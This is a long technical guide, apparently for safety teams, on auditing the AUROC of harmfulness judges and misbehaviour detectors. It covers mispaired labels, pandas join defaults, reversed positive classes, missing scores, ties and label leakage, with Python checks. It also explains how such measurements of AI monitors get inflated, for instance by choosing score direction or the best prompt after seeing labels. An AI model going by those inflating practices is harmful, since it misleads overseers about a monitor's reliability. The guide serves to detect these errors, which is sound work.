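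The fault was in UB-GOLD, a benchmark that provides shared code for many detectors. For some detectors, the code went through the test set once to collect scores and again to collect labels, then paired the two lists by position. The data loader reshuffled the test graphs on each pass, so the labels were in a different order from the scores.

Lu and Yan ran one affected detector, unchanged, on 13 datasets with five test splits each, or 65 splits in all. They computed the AUROC for each set of scores twice, first with the labels from the reshuffled pass and then with the scores' own labels. The table shows the results for seven of the datasets, on the paper's scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

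| Dataset | Positions with a different label | AUROC as released | AUROC with the right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 51% | 45.89 | 74.81 |
| AIDS | 33% | 50.63 | 71.50 |
| COLLAB | 50% | 49.55 | 50.49 |
| Tox21 p53 | 19% | 48.33 | 47.47 |
| BZR | 33% | 46.31 | 45.68 |
| PROTEINS_full | 48% | 49.48 | 32.41 |
| DD | 48% | 48.20 | 30.90 |
| Mean of all 65 splits | | 49.83 | 50.48 |

With the released pairing, every dataset's AUROC was between 45.89 and 54.64, as expected from random labels. Correcting the pairing widened the range to between 30.90 and 74.81. The error had hidden useful detection on REDDIT-BINARY and AIDS. On DD, it had raised the AUROC by 17 points, hiding a ranking far worse than chance.

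On COLLAB, BZR and Tox21 p53, the two figures differ by less than one point, so no one could have found the fault from the AUROC for one of these datasets alone. The averages over all the splits are almost as close, because the gains and losses cancel out.

The share of positions with a wrong label also understates the fault, because a randomly paired label can be right by chance. In BZR about 78% of the test graphs count as anomalies, so a random pairing should give the wrong label at about 34% of positions, and Lu and Yan found 33%. On Tox21 p53 the order was just as random, but 81% of the positions had the right label by chance.

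It is less clear how far the fault affected published results. Lu and Yan found that 45 of 52 published values for the simplest detectors were within three standard deviations of chance, as mismatched labels would be expected to produce. However, the graphs in several datasets have no distinguishing node features, so some of those detectors would score exactly 50 on them with any labels. A few published values, including one of 75.29 on DD, are far above chance, and the released code does not reproduce them. Lu and Yan don't claim to know how those values arose.

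Even a complete mismatch can give an AUROC well above 50. The benchmark's code evaluates a detector repeatedly during training and keeps the best result, which is usually above chance even if the results are random. When Lu and Yan replayed the mismatched evaluation for one family of detectors, the selected AUROCs were between 56 and 67. A safety team that tries twenty judge prompts on mismatched labels and reports the best one would usually get an AUROC above 50 for the same reason.

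### Rows read as columns

A related mistake is to arrange the data incorrectly before the labels are used. In *PsyDrift*, Mohammadpour, Shaeri and Middel (2026) trained a classifier to recognize autism from brain scans of 1,102 people. Their files had one row per point in time and one column per brain region. The program was supposed to correlate the regions with each other, but it correlated the time points instead. The AUROC was 0.571 with this error and 0.798 after they transposed the data. They note that the size of the difference is specific to their pipeline. Without the corrected run, 0.571 could easily have been mistaken for the result of a weak method on a hard problem.

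The labels were correct in that case, and no check on the join would have found the error. Checking the table's shape probably would have, since 200 regions should give a 200-by-200 table.

This mistake can occur when a safety evaluation pairs scores with labels. If a program collects the first response to every prompt and then the second response to every prompt, while the label file keeps each prompt's responses together, the two lists have the same length but different orders. Matching them by position gives an AUROC of 0.25 for the ten responses.

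### Joining on the wrong key

Joining on a key avoids the problems of matching rows by position, provided the key identifies exactly one record in each file. Prompt text often fails this condition. The human-labelled StrongREJECT set, for instance, has responses from four generators, and Guo and colleagues had to group them by prompt when computing confidence intervals.

If each prompt has *k* responses, joining on the prompt matches each of the *k* scores with each of the *k* labels. That gives *k* × *k* rows per prompt, of which only *k* are correct, so (*k* − 1)/*k* of the rows are mismatched, or three quarters with four responses per prompt. If the labels of responses to the same prompt are independent, the shuffling formula applies, and with four responses an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.60. If all the responses to a prompt share a label, the join does not change the AUROC. Most data will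 fall between these two cases. In every case, four responses per prompt give the table four times as many rows as it should have, which makes the usual standard error about half its proper size.

Fan-out is easy to notice because it adds rows, but the mismatch is harder to notice when the labels come from a lookup table. If a programmer loads the labels into a Python dictionary with the prompt as the key, each new label for a prompt overwrites the previous one, and every response receives the label of the last response to its prompt. The row count is correct, but *k* − 1 of the *k* responses to each prompt have a label that belongs to another response. A sign of this error is that labels vary within a prompt in the label file but never in the joined table.

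Many evaluators join their tables with pandas, a Python library for tabular data, whose *merge* function has some risky defaults. If the programmer doesn't name a key, it joins on every column the two tables share, and by default it drops rows that have no match. Suppose both files have an "id" column and a "label" column, but "label" is the judge's verdict in the score file and the gold label in the other. *Merge* then keeps only the records the judge got right. If the verdicts use a threshold of 0.5, it drops records 4 and 9 of the ten responses, and the AUROC of the remaining eight is 1.

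According to the pandas documentation, *merge* matches rows with a null (missing) key to each other, unlike joins in most SQL databases. If 30 score rows and 30 label rows have lost their identifiers, the joined table gains 900 meaningless rows. Crashed or repeated runs are a likely source of rows without identifiers.

Keys also have to match character for character. A prompt with a line break at the end doesn't match the same prompt without one. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. Spreadsheets turn the identifier 007 into 7. Truncation can also make different keys equal. Many jailbreak prompts open with the same long preamble, so their first 200 characters may be identical, and a join on those characters then pairs each score with the labels of several prompts.

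When a key in one file has no match in the other, the default inner join drops the row. *Validating a merge*, a course text on pandas, warns that this throws away the errors, so the analyst never sees them. The lost rows are unlikely to be a random sample. Accents, unusual symbols and line breaks are more common in some languages and in code. A judge may do better or worse on those texts than on the rest, and dropping them would then change the AUROC.

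The hardest fault to detect occurs when labels describe an older set of responses. This happens when an evaluator updates the model under test, generates new responses to the same prompts and saves them under the same identifiers without relabelling them. Every key is unique and every row has a match, so the join looks correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses were harmful before the update and 300 are harmful now, but 60 changed from harmful to harmless and 60 changed the other way. Then 12% of the labels are wrong. If the judge scores the changed responses no differently from other harmful or harmless responses, the measured AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.786.

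### The checks in order

The code below assumes two pandas tables. The *scores* table has an identifier, the prompt and response that the judge read, the judge's score, and a hash of that text. The *labels* table has an identifier, the gold label, and a hash of the text that the labeller read. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text, even one extra space, produces a different string.

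**Unique keys.** Each *assert* stops the program if its condition is false.

```python
for table in (scores, labels):
    assert table["id"].notna().all()
    assert table["id"].is_unique
```

If this fails because several responses share an identifier, the fix is to join on several fields, such as the prompt number, generator and sample number. Deleting the duplicates would also stop the error, but it would keep an arbitrary label for each key, as the dictionary does.

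The expected row count should come from the design of the evaluation, because comparing the two files only with each other would miss any records absent from both.

```python
expected = n_prompts * n_generators * n_samples
assert len(scores) == len(labels) == expected
```

Published counts can show exactly how many answers are missing. For example, Guo and colleagues report that their detector produced an answer for 1,360 of the 1,361 responses in the StrongREJECT human set.

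**Unmatched rows on both sides.** Current versions of pandas can list the rows in either table that have no partner in the other.

```python
no_label = scores.merge(labels, on="id", how="left_anti")
no_score = scores.merge(labels, on="id", how="right_anti")
print(len(no_label), len(no_score))
```

Equal numbers of unmatched rows in the two tables suggest that a key changed form, so the same records are unmatched in both. Unmatched rows in only one table suggest that records are missing from the other. The auditor should read some of these rows and look for what they have in common, such as length, language or generator.

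**A declared one-to-one join.** The *validate* option makes pandas raise an error if a key occurs more than once in either table.

```python
joined = scores.merge(
    labels, on="id", how="outer",
    validate="one_to_one", indicator=True,
    suffixes=("_judged", "_labelled"))
assert len(joined) == expected
assert (joined["_merge"] == "both").all()
```

The *validate* option tests only whether keys are unique, so it is not enough on its own. An inner join could lose half the records and still pass. If each table has one row with a null key, pandas will pair those two rows, and the merge will also pass. An outer join keeps every row, and the *indicator* option adds a column that records whether each row came from the left table, the right table or both. *Validating a merge* recommends using *validate*, an outer join and *indicator* together. An auditor reading someone else's code should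 also look for *validate="many_to_many"*, which looks like a safeguard but performs no check.

**Hashes of the full judged text.** Of the automatic checks, only this one finds labels that belong to older responses.

```python
import hashlib, json

def text_hash(prompt, response):
    text = json.dumps([prompt, response])
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

assert (joined["hash_judged"]
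        == joined["hash_labelled"]).all()
```

The evaluation program should compute its hash when it calls the judge, from the prompt and response it sends, and the labelling program should compute its hash from the text it displays. If someone later computes both hashes from the same response file, they will always match, even if the judge and the labeller were given different text.

Some differences will be trivial, such as a line break that one program removed. An auditor can strip such characters from both texts and compare again. Other differences are real findings, such as when a transcript exceeded the judge's input limit and the program cut off the end. The judge and the labeller then read different texts, and the harmful part may have been in the missing portion.

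The hash works better as a check than as the join key, because two samples from the same model on the same prompt are often the same short refusal and so have the same hash. Published hashes also let outsiders confirm that they have the same data. Lu and Yan released SHA-256 hashes of their synthetic test data, along with scores for individual graphs that let anyone recompute an AUROC.

Older label files often contain only identifiers and labels. The auditor then needs to find the responses the labellers read, perhaps in the labelling tool's records, and compute the hashes from those. If nobody kept the responses, checking the files cannot establish that the labels are current, and the only safe option is to relabel a sample.

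**Twenty joined rows, read by eye.** The sample should include equal numbers from each label.

```python
sample = joined.groupby("gold").sample(10, random_state=1)
print(sample[["prompt", "response", "score", "gold"]])
```

When harmful texts are rare, drawing the rows by label makes a wrong label much more likely to turn up. In the earlier example, 2% of the records are harmful and a fifth of the labels are shuffled. Twenty rows drawn at random would contain no wrong label about 85% of the time. That chance falls to about 11% for ten rows labelled harmful, because roughly a fifth of the records with that label are really benign.

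A mismatched label usually looks different from a labeller's mistake. Labellers tend to make understandable errors on borderline texts, whereas a mismatch can label a plain refusal "harmful" or working instructions for a weapon "benign". If the labellers left comments, comparing each comment with its text is an even better check, because a remark about a phishing email can't belong to a response about door locks.

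An auditor who can run the evaluation program but can't easily follow its code can shuffle the rows of the saved score file, keeping each score with its identifier, and rerun the join and the metric. The AUROC will stay the same if the program joins on a key, but will almost always change if it pairs scores with labels by position. Lu and Yan found a similar fault in a detector called HC-GLAD. Its code gave parts of neighbouring graphs the same internal identifiers, so its AUROC moved by about 2.5 points depending on the order of the test graphs.

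Shuffling the labels shows what AUROC to expect when the pairing is completely lost. With 300 harmful and 700 benign records, about 95% of random pairings give an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54. If the reported value is in that range, either the judge can barely tell harmful texts from benign ones or the program has lost the pairing. Guo and colleagues used a similar control when they compared how their detector performed with different information. They considered only questions whose AUROC fell to chance when they permuted the detector's answers across items. A value well above the range rules out a complete mismatch, unless someone chose it as the best of many runs, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. A judge with a true AUROC of 0.90 would still get 0.70 with half of its labels shuffled.

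## Checking the positive class, missing scores and ties

The join checks confirm that each score is paired with the label for the same text, but they don't verify what either column means. Every row can still match when a program treats "safe" as the class to detect, scores an unreadable reply as zero, or replaces a probability with a yes or no.

### Which class counts as positive

Treating the wrong class as positive changes the AUROC of the ten responses in the first section from 0.875 to 0.125. In general, it changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A.

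Someone will probably investigate an AUROC of 0.125. But reversing the positive class for a weak judge changes its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.40, and people could easily take 0.40 to mean that the judge doesn't work on a hard test set.

The reversal often comes from a default. According to scikit-learn's documentation, *roc_auc_score* expects the probability of the class with the "greater" label. For the numbers 0 and 1 that is 1. For text labels it is whichever comes later in sorted order, and capital letters sort before lower-case ones. The choice of words therefore decides the result, as the ten responses show when a high score means harmful:

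| Label for harmful texts | Label for benign texts | Class treated as positive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | benign | harmful | 0.875 |
| unsafe | safe | unsafe | 0.875 |
| harmful | safe | safe | 0.125 |
| Harmful | benign | benign | 0.125 |
| jailbreak | refusal | refusal | 0.125 |

The function gives no warning in any of these cases. Scikit-learn's *roc_curve*, which returns the points of the curve, is stricter. It has an argument for naming the positive class, and it raises an error if the labels are text and the programmer hasn't named one.

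Other tools number the classes in order of appearance. The pandas function *factorize* does this by default, so the first label in the file becomes 0 and the other becomes 1. Record 1 of the ten responses is harmful, so harmful becomes 0 and the AUROC is 0.125. Re-sorting the file so that a benign record comes first changes the AUROC to 0.875.

Lu and Yan found a fault of this kind in UB-GOLD, the benchmark with the reshuffled labels described in the previous section. Two of its tasks, HSE and PPAR-gamma, come from Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals. The detectors train only on "normal" molecules and should then flag active molecules, those that set off the toxicity test, as abnormal. But for training, the loader coded the first label in the file as 0 and the other as 1, and selected the molecules coded 1 as normal. Both training files begin with an inactive molecule, so the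 detectors learned to treat active molecules as normal and then had to flag them as abnormal.

Lu and Yan excluded both tasks. Reversing the scores would not have fixed the problem, because the detectors had learned from the wrong class and needed retraining. A safety team could make the same mistake by training a judge with one loader and testing it with another, so an auditor should check the label coding in both loaders.

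### Reversal in part of the data

As in the earlier merged test set, reversing the labels on only some of the rows pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose records 1 to 5 come from one source and records 6 to 10 from another that codes harmful as 0. The merged set then has five records labelled harmful and five labelled benign, and the AUROC is 16/25, or 0.64.

The fault is visible in the AUROC within each source, which is 1 for the first source but 0.167 instead of 0.833 for the second.

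Scores can also have mixed directions, for example if the team changed the judge's template halfway through and the judge now rates how safe the response is. Reversing the scores of records 6 to 10, so that 0.60 becomes 0.40, gives an AUROC of 0.667. This error still shows up in the AUROC by source, but not in the share of records labelled harmful, the check recommended in the earlier section on label errors, because reversing the scores doesn't change the labels.

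Column names are a common cause of confusion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* asks a judge whether each response to a dangerous question is "accurate", meaning that it conveys the harmful answer in the reference, so "true" is the bad outcome. It also measures the models' accuracy on harmless questions from a separate benchmark, MIRAGE, where an accurate answer is the good outcome. Merging the two sets of results under one heading would give that column two opposite meanings.

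Sometimes the direction of the score changes from record to record within one source. Guo and colleagues show their detector a scene from a game with two options, A and B, and ask which would be misbehaviour. They don't tell the detector which option the tested model picked. If the model chose B, the score is the probability that B is bad, and if it chose A, the score is 1 minus that probability. A program that left out the subtraction would reverse the score of every record where the model chose A. To find the mistake, an auditor would have to group the records by the chosen option.

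A similar error can occur when a judge writes "safe" or "unsafe" and a program saves the probability of the word it wrote instead of the probability of "unsafe". A confident "safe" then gets a high score, just like a confident "unsafe". For the ten responses, this error replaces every score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score and lowers the AUROC to 0.458.

### Choosing the direction after seeing the labels

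An evaluator who gets an AUROC of 0.22 might change the sign of the scores and report 0.78. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how this would affect a comparison of detectors that look for unusual nodes in a network, such as fraudulent accounts. It scores every detector in the direction that the detector's own paper or code specifies. On Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, a detector called DIF had an AUROC of 22.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Flipping its scores gives 77.9, which is higher than the 74.5 of the paper's proposed method.

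Xu and colleagues also checked the scores themselves and found a mean of 0.335 for normal transactions and 0.303 for illicit ones. The detector had therefore ranked them the wrong way round, and missing data was not the cause. They call a flip made with the test labels an oracle operation, because someone using the detector without labels could not know that it was needed. They report the flipped figures only as a diagnostic.

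Their audit covers four cases, and flipping would have changed the winner in two of them. Three other detectors in their main comparison had AUROCs between 11 and 15 on Elliptic, and a flip would have raised them to between 85 and 89. Because flipping the sign can change results this much, evaluators have to set the sign convention before computing any AUROC.

Choosing the score direction that gives the higher AUROC inflates the result even for a judge that scores at random. Such a judge's AUROC, A, falls above or below 0.5 by chance, and taking the larger of A and 1 − A moves every value below 0.5 to the same distance above it. On a set with 20 harmful and 80 benign records, the judge would average about 0.56. On a set the size of the ten-response example, it would average 0.66. A team that picks the direction separately for each of many small test sets adds this bias to every result.

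Scikit-learn doesn't automatically choose which class should score higher, but *pROC*, a widely used R package, does by default. It picks the class with the higher median score and prints a message with the direction it chose. Its manual advises setting the direction by hand when resampling or randomizing data, because the results are otherwise biased upwards.

With that default, reversing all the labels leaves the AUROC for the ten responses at 0.875. The default also prevents the check by source from detecting reversed labels. In the example with two sources, *pROC* would set the direction separately for each source and report 1 and 0.833, with no sign that one source had reversed labels.

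An evaluator can legitimately set the direction of a score from its definition or by cross-validation. Lu and Yan changed the sign of one detector's scores because its paper defines the score as the probability of being normal. Guo and colleagues used response length as a simple baseline. They didn't know in advance whether longer responses would be worse, so they used cross-validation, choosing the sign on one part of the data and measuring the result on another. For a safety judge, the template normally settles the direction. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, the auditor should look for the line of code that reversed something and correct it.

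### Replies without a score

Suppose the program can't read the judge's reply to record 9, the harmful response that should have scored 0.35. Scikit-learn refuses to compute an AUROC from missing values, so the programmer has to do something about the gap. The choice has a large effect:

| Treatment of record 9 | Correct pairs, ties as half | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original score of 0.35 | 21 of 24 | 0.875 |
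| Dropped | 17 of 18 | 0.944 |
| Filled with 0 | 17 of 24 | 0.708 |
| Filled with 0.5 | 22 of 24 | 0.917 |
| Filled with 1 | 23 of 24 | 0.958 |

Dropping the record raises the AUROC because it was the harmful response that the judge ranked worst. Filling in the seemingly neutral score of 0.5 also raises it, because that places the record above five of the six benign ones, higher than the judge's own score did. Three of the four treatments raise the judge's AUROC when it fails to answer.

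In a larger set, the error depends on which texts cause the failures. A judge with a true AUROC of 0.90 might fail on 10% of the harmful texts and none of the benign ones, perhaps because it is a general-purpose model that refuses to discuss harmful texts. If the failed texts are otherwise typical, dropping them leaves the AUROC at 0.90. Replacing the missing scores with a value below all the others lowers it to 0.81, and using a value above all the others raises it to 0.91.

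*RAG-Safety-Bench* reports filling in missing labels this way. Its accuracy judge scored 6,920 responses and returned an empty label for 5% of them, or about 346. The benchmark counted these as "false", meaning that the response had not conveyed the harmful answer. The effect is easy to bound because the benchmark reports rates and not an AUROC. If every empty label should have been "true", the overall rate would be five percentage points too low, making the tested models look less dangerous than they are. Two people checked 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 95% and 96% of them, but the sample covered the true and false labels together, so there is no separate agreement figure for the empty ones.

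The same benchmark used another judge to sort 4,065 refusals by reason, and 4% of those labels were empty. The benchmark assigned these to "other" by default. When the researchers read responses from that category, they concluded that most could have counted as refusals for safety reasons.

A sensible fill for a missing score copies what the deployed system would do when the judge fails. If the system would block the response, the fill should be the highest possible score, and if it would let the response through, the lowest. The AUROC then measures the judge and its fallback together, as they would be deployed. A fill of 0.5 matches a real system only if that system sends failures to a middle tier, such as human review. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

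Guo and colleagues compare AUROCs only for scoring methods that give an answer on at least 90% of the items. This limits the problem of missing scores but doesn't remove it. One of their privacy benchmarks has 300 items, of which 27 are positive. A method could abstain on 26 of those 27 and still meet the requirement, and its AUROC would then depend on a single positive item. An audit therefore has to calculate the share of missing scores separately for harmful and benign records.

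Some parsing mistakes produce a wrong score instead of a missing one. The word "unsafe" contains "safe", so a program that searches the reply for "safe" before "unsafe" marks "unsafe" replies as safe. A program that takes the first digit it finds will read "On a scale from 0 to 3, this is a 3" as 0. The worst mistake is to return 0 whenever the parser finds no score, because the score file then has no missing values and you can't tell from it how many replies the parser failed to read.

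### Ties and coarse scores

A threshold of 0.5 turns the judge's probabilities for the ten responses into yes/no verdicts, with records 1, 3, 4 and 6 flagged. Of the 24 pairs of one harmful and one benign response, 15 have only the harmful response flagged, and eight have the same verdict for both. Counting each tie as half gives 19 of 24, so the AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.792 although the judge and the texts are the same.

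For yes/no verdicts, the AUROC follows directly from the two error rates. Write T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. A pair is in the right order if the judge flags the harmful text and not the benign one, which has a share of T(1 − F). It is a tie if the judge flags both, with a share of TF, or neither, with a share of (1 − T)(1 − F). Adding half the ties to the correct pairs gives:

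AUROC of a yes/no verdict = (1 + T − F)/2

For the ten responses, the AUROC computed from verdicts is (1 + 0.75 − 0.167)/2 = 0.792. This is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, often called balanced accuracy. It depends on the threshold, so the same judge gets 0.833 at a threshold of 0.35 and 0.75 at 0.8. The usual reason for choosing AUROC is that it doesn't depend on a threshold, and computing it from verdicts loses that advantage.

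Guo and colleagues measured this loss on real benchmarks. They asked their detector the same question in different answer formats and used either the probabilities or only the top answer as the score. With a choice between yes, no and undetermined, the top answer ranked examples worse than the probability from a plain yes/no question on 28 of 30 benchmarks. With a three-level rating, the most likely level did worse than the yes/no probability on 24 of 31 benchmarks and better on 5, but the probability-weighted average level did better on 19 of the 31. An evaluator can therefore use a coarse rating scale if they keep the probability of each level.

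Applying thresholds early is even more harmful when a score combines several answers. Guo and colleagues tested rubrics that converted each answer to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 before combining the answers. These rubrics scored lower than the best single direct question on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with a median difference of 0.137.

Coarse scores don't always lower the AUROC. If the judge had rated the ten responses from 0 to 3, with cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the AUROC would be 0.896. Two wrongly ordered pairs would become ties and gain half a point each, while one correctly ordered pair would become a tie and lose half a point. A comparison of a fine-scored judge with a coarse-scored one should therefore test how much the coarseness changes the AUROC.

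One such test used the human-labelled StrongREJECT responses. Guo and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.971, and the benchmark's own scorer, which has only nine possible scores, had 0.929. When they reduced the detector's scores to nine levels as well, its AUROC fell only to 0.962. Coarseness therefore accounts for about 0.009 of the original 0.042 gap, and the rest appears to be a real difference in how well the two rank these responses.

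They broke the scorer's ties at random, which agrees with half credit on average but adds some noise. Home-made code can be much further off if it sorts the records by score and goes through them one at a time, leaving tied records in file order. It would report 0.958 for the yes/no verdicts above if the harmful records came first in the file, and 0.625 if the benign ones did. Rounding can create such ties unexpectedly, because a file with two decimal places stores both 0.9991 and 0.9999 as 1.00.

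### Partial harm and refusals

Gold labels often start with more categories than harmful and benign. Record 6, which gives some usable lock-opening instructions with a disclaimer, could plausibly be labelled "partial". Suppose the raters gave records 6 and 9 that label and called only records 1 and 3 fully harmful. The AUROC is 0.875 if partial counts as harmful, and 1 if partial counts as benign or the evaluator drops the partial records. The judge scores records 1 and 3 above all the others, so it looks perfect under any rule that takes the partial records out of the harmful class.

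Counting a partial record as benign can also lower the AUROC. If only record 6 is partial, the AUROC falls to 0.857, because the judge gave that record a fairly high score.

None of these rules is wrong, but each gives the judge something different to detect, and the choice can affect a large part of the data. To build its test conditions, *RAG-Safety-Bench* used a model to assess whether each document contained the answer to a dangerous question. Of the 346 documents in the condition meant to include the answer, the model rated 200 "yes" and 146 "partial", and the benchmark kept both. In the condition with related documents but no answer, the benchmark accepted only documents rated a clear "no". This separates the two conditions cleanly, but a stricter rule that accepted only "yes" would exclude 42% of the documents in the first condition.

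Treating "refused" as "safe" is a cruder conversion that can mislabel both harmful and harmless responses. In one *RAG-Safety-Bench* example, a model first explained that its documents lacked the information, then described how to disperse a chemical agent. A rule that looks for an apology or a disclaimer in the first sentence would label this response safe. When human annotators disagreed with the benchmark's refusal judge, it was almost always because they thought the response wasn't a refusal. Another model didn't refuse a question about intercepting network traffic, but its answer was harmless advice on protecting a network.

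A refusal may also be weak evidence of the model's safety. *RAG-Safety-Bench* separates refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of information, and the latter became more common when the model received irrelevant documents. The text of both kinds is harmless, so a judge of single responses should give both a low score. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model would help with a dangerous request has to distinguish the two.

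If a general-purpose judge replies that it can't assist with harmful content, a program that searches for refusal phrases may record that the tested model refused and label a harmful response as safe. The judge's refusal is a parse failure and belongs with the missing scores.

### A check for each fault

The code below continues from the joined table in the previous section and assumes a *source* column naming each record's dataset. It first codes the labels explicitly, so that the positive class doesn't depend on a default.

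```python
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

joined["y"] = joined["gold"].map({"harmful": 1, "benign": 0})
assert joined["y"].notna().all()
```

Any label outside the list, such as "Harmful" or "partial", becomes a missing value and stops the program. The auditor should also read the ten texts with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. This takes a few minutes, needs no labels, and shows whether a high score means harmful.

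Partial reversals show up in the AUROC by source:

```python
parsed = joined[joined["score"].notna()]
for name, part in parsed.groupby("source"):
    print(name, len(part), part["y"].mean(),
          roc_auc_score(part["y"], part["score"]))
```

The labels and scores of any source with an AUROC well below 0.5 are worth checking, unless the source is very small. The loop is also worth repeating for anything else that might change the direction, such as the judge's template or the option the tested model chose.

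An auditor can check whether a program picks the score direction itself by multiplying every score by −1 and rerunning the program. If the direction is fixed, an AUROC of 0.875 becomes 0.125. If the program prints 0.875 both times, it is choosing the direction from the labels, perhaps through a default like the one in *pROC* or a line that takes the larger of A and 1 − A.

For parse failures, the parser must return a missing value and never a number. The auditor can then count the failures in each class and compute the AUROC under both fallback rules:

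```python
joined["failed"] = joined["score"].isna()
print(joined.groupby("gold")["failed"].agg(["sum", "mean"]))

for fill in (-1, 2):   # below and above every real score
    filled = joined["score"].fillna(fill)
    print(fill, roc_auc_score(joined["y"], filled))

print(joined["score"].value_counts().head())
```

With record 9 unparsed, the two ways of filling in its score give AUROCs of 0.708 and 0.958. If the results are this far apart, the parsing failures need fixing before the AUROC is reported. The last line lists the most common scores. Many records at exactly 0, 0.5 or −1 suggest that an earlier step has already filled in missing scores, and reading the judge's raw replies for those records will show whether it has.

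The same list shows how coarse the scores are. If it contains only two values, the program is using yes/no verdicts. An auditor who has only a published report can check whether the reported AUROC equals (1 + T − F)/2, the formula for verdicts. If it does, it almost certainly came from verdicts. To test how a program handles ties, the auditor can give every record the same score. The AUROC should then be exactly 0.5, whatever the order of the file.

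If the gold labels began as ratings, the auditor should recompute the AUROC at every possible cut between negative and positive, and once more without the middle ratings. The report has to state which cut it used, because a judge could get 0.95 under one cut and 0.80 under another and still be a good judge.

Finally, a cross-table of refusals against gold labels shows whether someone has used refusal as a substitute for the gold label. Unless it is very small, a realistic set should include some benign responses that are not refusals, and perhaps a few that open with a refusal but go on to give harmful content. If every refusal is benign and every other response is harmful, the gold labels were probably taken from the refusal column, and the AUROC measures how well the judge recognizes refusals.

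## Checking that gold labels have not reached the judge

If information about the labels affects the judge's scores, the AUROC can be too high even when the program pairs every score with its own label and reads both columns correctly. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage. Most join errors lower a good judge's AUROC, which gives someone a reason to look for them, but few teams investigate the higher AUROC that leakage produces.

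Label information can reach a judge's scores through the judge's input, through gold labels that come from the judge or a similar model, and through choices the team makes after seeing the test results.

### Reference columns in the judge's input

The join described earlier puts each record's text, score and gold label in one table. The AUROC calculation needs that table, but the table is a bad source for the judge's input. If a team tries a new template by looping over the joined table and inserting each whole row, the judge reads the gold label along with the response.

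Labels can leak through columns less obvious than one called "gold", such as a rater's comment, a harm category that is blank for benign records, or a file path like *harmful/0132.txt*. Even a partial leak inflates the AUROC. Suppose a judge with a true AUROC of 0.80 receives such a field for a random 20% of the records and uses it to score the harmful ones at the very top and the benign ones at the very bottom. Every harmful–benign pair that includes one of those records is then in the right order. The other 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of pairs are still in the right order 80% of the time, so the AUROC rises to 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 = 0.872.

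*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) describes a subtler leak. The detector predicted whether a language model's written reasoning on a maths problem had led to a wrong answer, and one input was the number of steps in the annotated solution. That number doesn't reveal the answer, but problems with longer solutions are probably harder, so it helps predict which answers are wrong. An early version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.791 with this input and 0.717 without it. A deployed detector has no annotated solution, so Hegde removed the input and added an assertion that rejects anything derived from the reference solution.

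An evaluator can also supply such a field deliberately. Guo and colleagues used several privacy benchmarks, including PrivacyLens, which comes with a list of secrets. A response is positive only if it discloses something on the list. Adding the list to the input of their detector, Jev, raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95.

Whether 0.95 is fair depends on where the judge will run. A field is legitimate if a deployed monitor would also have it. Guo and colleagues call such fields "deployable", and call a field a "label key" if it is part of the label's definition. They class the PrivacyLens list as a label key. But a company that checks its own assistant's messages against a register of confidential items would have such a list, so 0.95 is more relevant to it. A monitor of general chat traffic would have no list, and its operator should expect something closer to 0.79.

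The tested model's instructions are a clearer case, because the operator usually wrote them. Showing Jev the goal the tested model had been given raised Jev's AUROC by 0.050 on a deception benchmark. This was the only clear gain among the four benchmarks where Guo and colleagues added missing deployable information, whereas adding label keys gave a clear gain on 4 of 11. A large jump from one extra field is therefore a good reason to check where the field came from.

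Giving a judge the label key can change what it detects. One test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used a label that actually depended on whether the tested model's answer was correct. Giving Jev the true answer raised its AUROC on that label from 0.540 to 0.941, but lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288 on a label for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion.

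Removing a column doesn't always remove its information. Guo and colleagues hid the correct verdict in one set of conversations about unsupported claims, but the user argues against that verdict in every conversation, so a reader could infer it. Jev seems to have made little use of this hint, because stating the verdict outright still raised its AUROC by 0.177.

Leaks can also happen after the judge has replied. On a prompt-injection benchmark, code that compared Jev's answer with a gold label in the metadata produced an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.55 for Jev's answers alone. Guo and colleagues excluded combinations like this one. They also shuffled Jev's answers across items as a control, which exposed another leak. One rule combined Jev's answers with the tested model's confidence, which is part of that benchmark's label definition. Its AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 after the shuffle,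 so much of the signal came from the code. This test can't detect a leak into the judge's input, because shuffling the answers also scrambles whatever the judge took from the leaked field.

### Gold labels from the judge or a close relative

Labels made by thresholding the judge's own score always give an AUROC of 1. For the ten-response set, labels made with a threshold of 0.5 differ from the original gold labels only on records 4 and 9, the judge's two mistakes, but using them raises the AUROC from 0.875 to 1.

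Labels from a similar model have a similar effect if that model makes some of the same mistakes. If it also gets record 4 wrong but gets record 9 right, the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. If it gets record 9 wrong but record 4 right, the AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95.

An evaluator who reuses a public benchmark can accidentally test a judge against its own labels. Guo and colleagues list the source of the labels for all 44 of their benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled ten, GPT-4o labelled eight, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the two from JailbreakBench. None of these models is the detector they were testing. But an evaluator who used those JailbreakBench labels to test Llama Guard 3 would be comparing the model with itself, and with the same template and settings the AUROC would be close to 1.

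*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatically evaluating written reports, warns about a related problem, in which a model scores text it also wrote. This can happen by accident when two steps of an evaluation use the same underlying model or similar prompts. The researchers found that their method resisted this problem when they used a different model family and tied its judgments to source documents. Both precautions seem sensible for a team choosing a model to label a judge's test set.

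Guo and colleagues call a label validated if a fixed rule derives it from a known correct answer, or if they measured its scorer's agreement with people. Jev's median AUROC for a generic question was 0.872 on the 8 benchmarks with validated labels and 0.949 on the 20 with unvalidated labels, which came mostly from LLM judges. This difference could look like evidence of circular labels.

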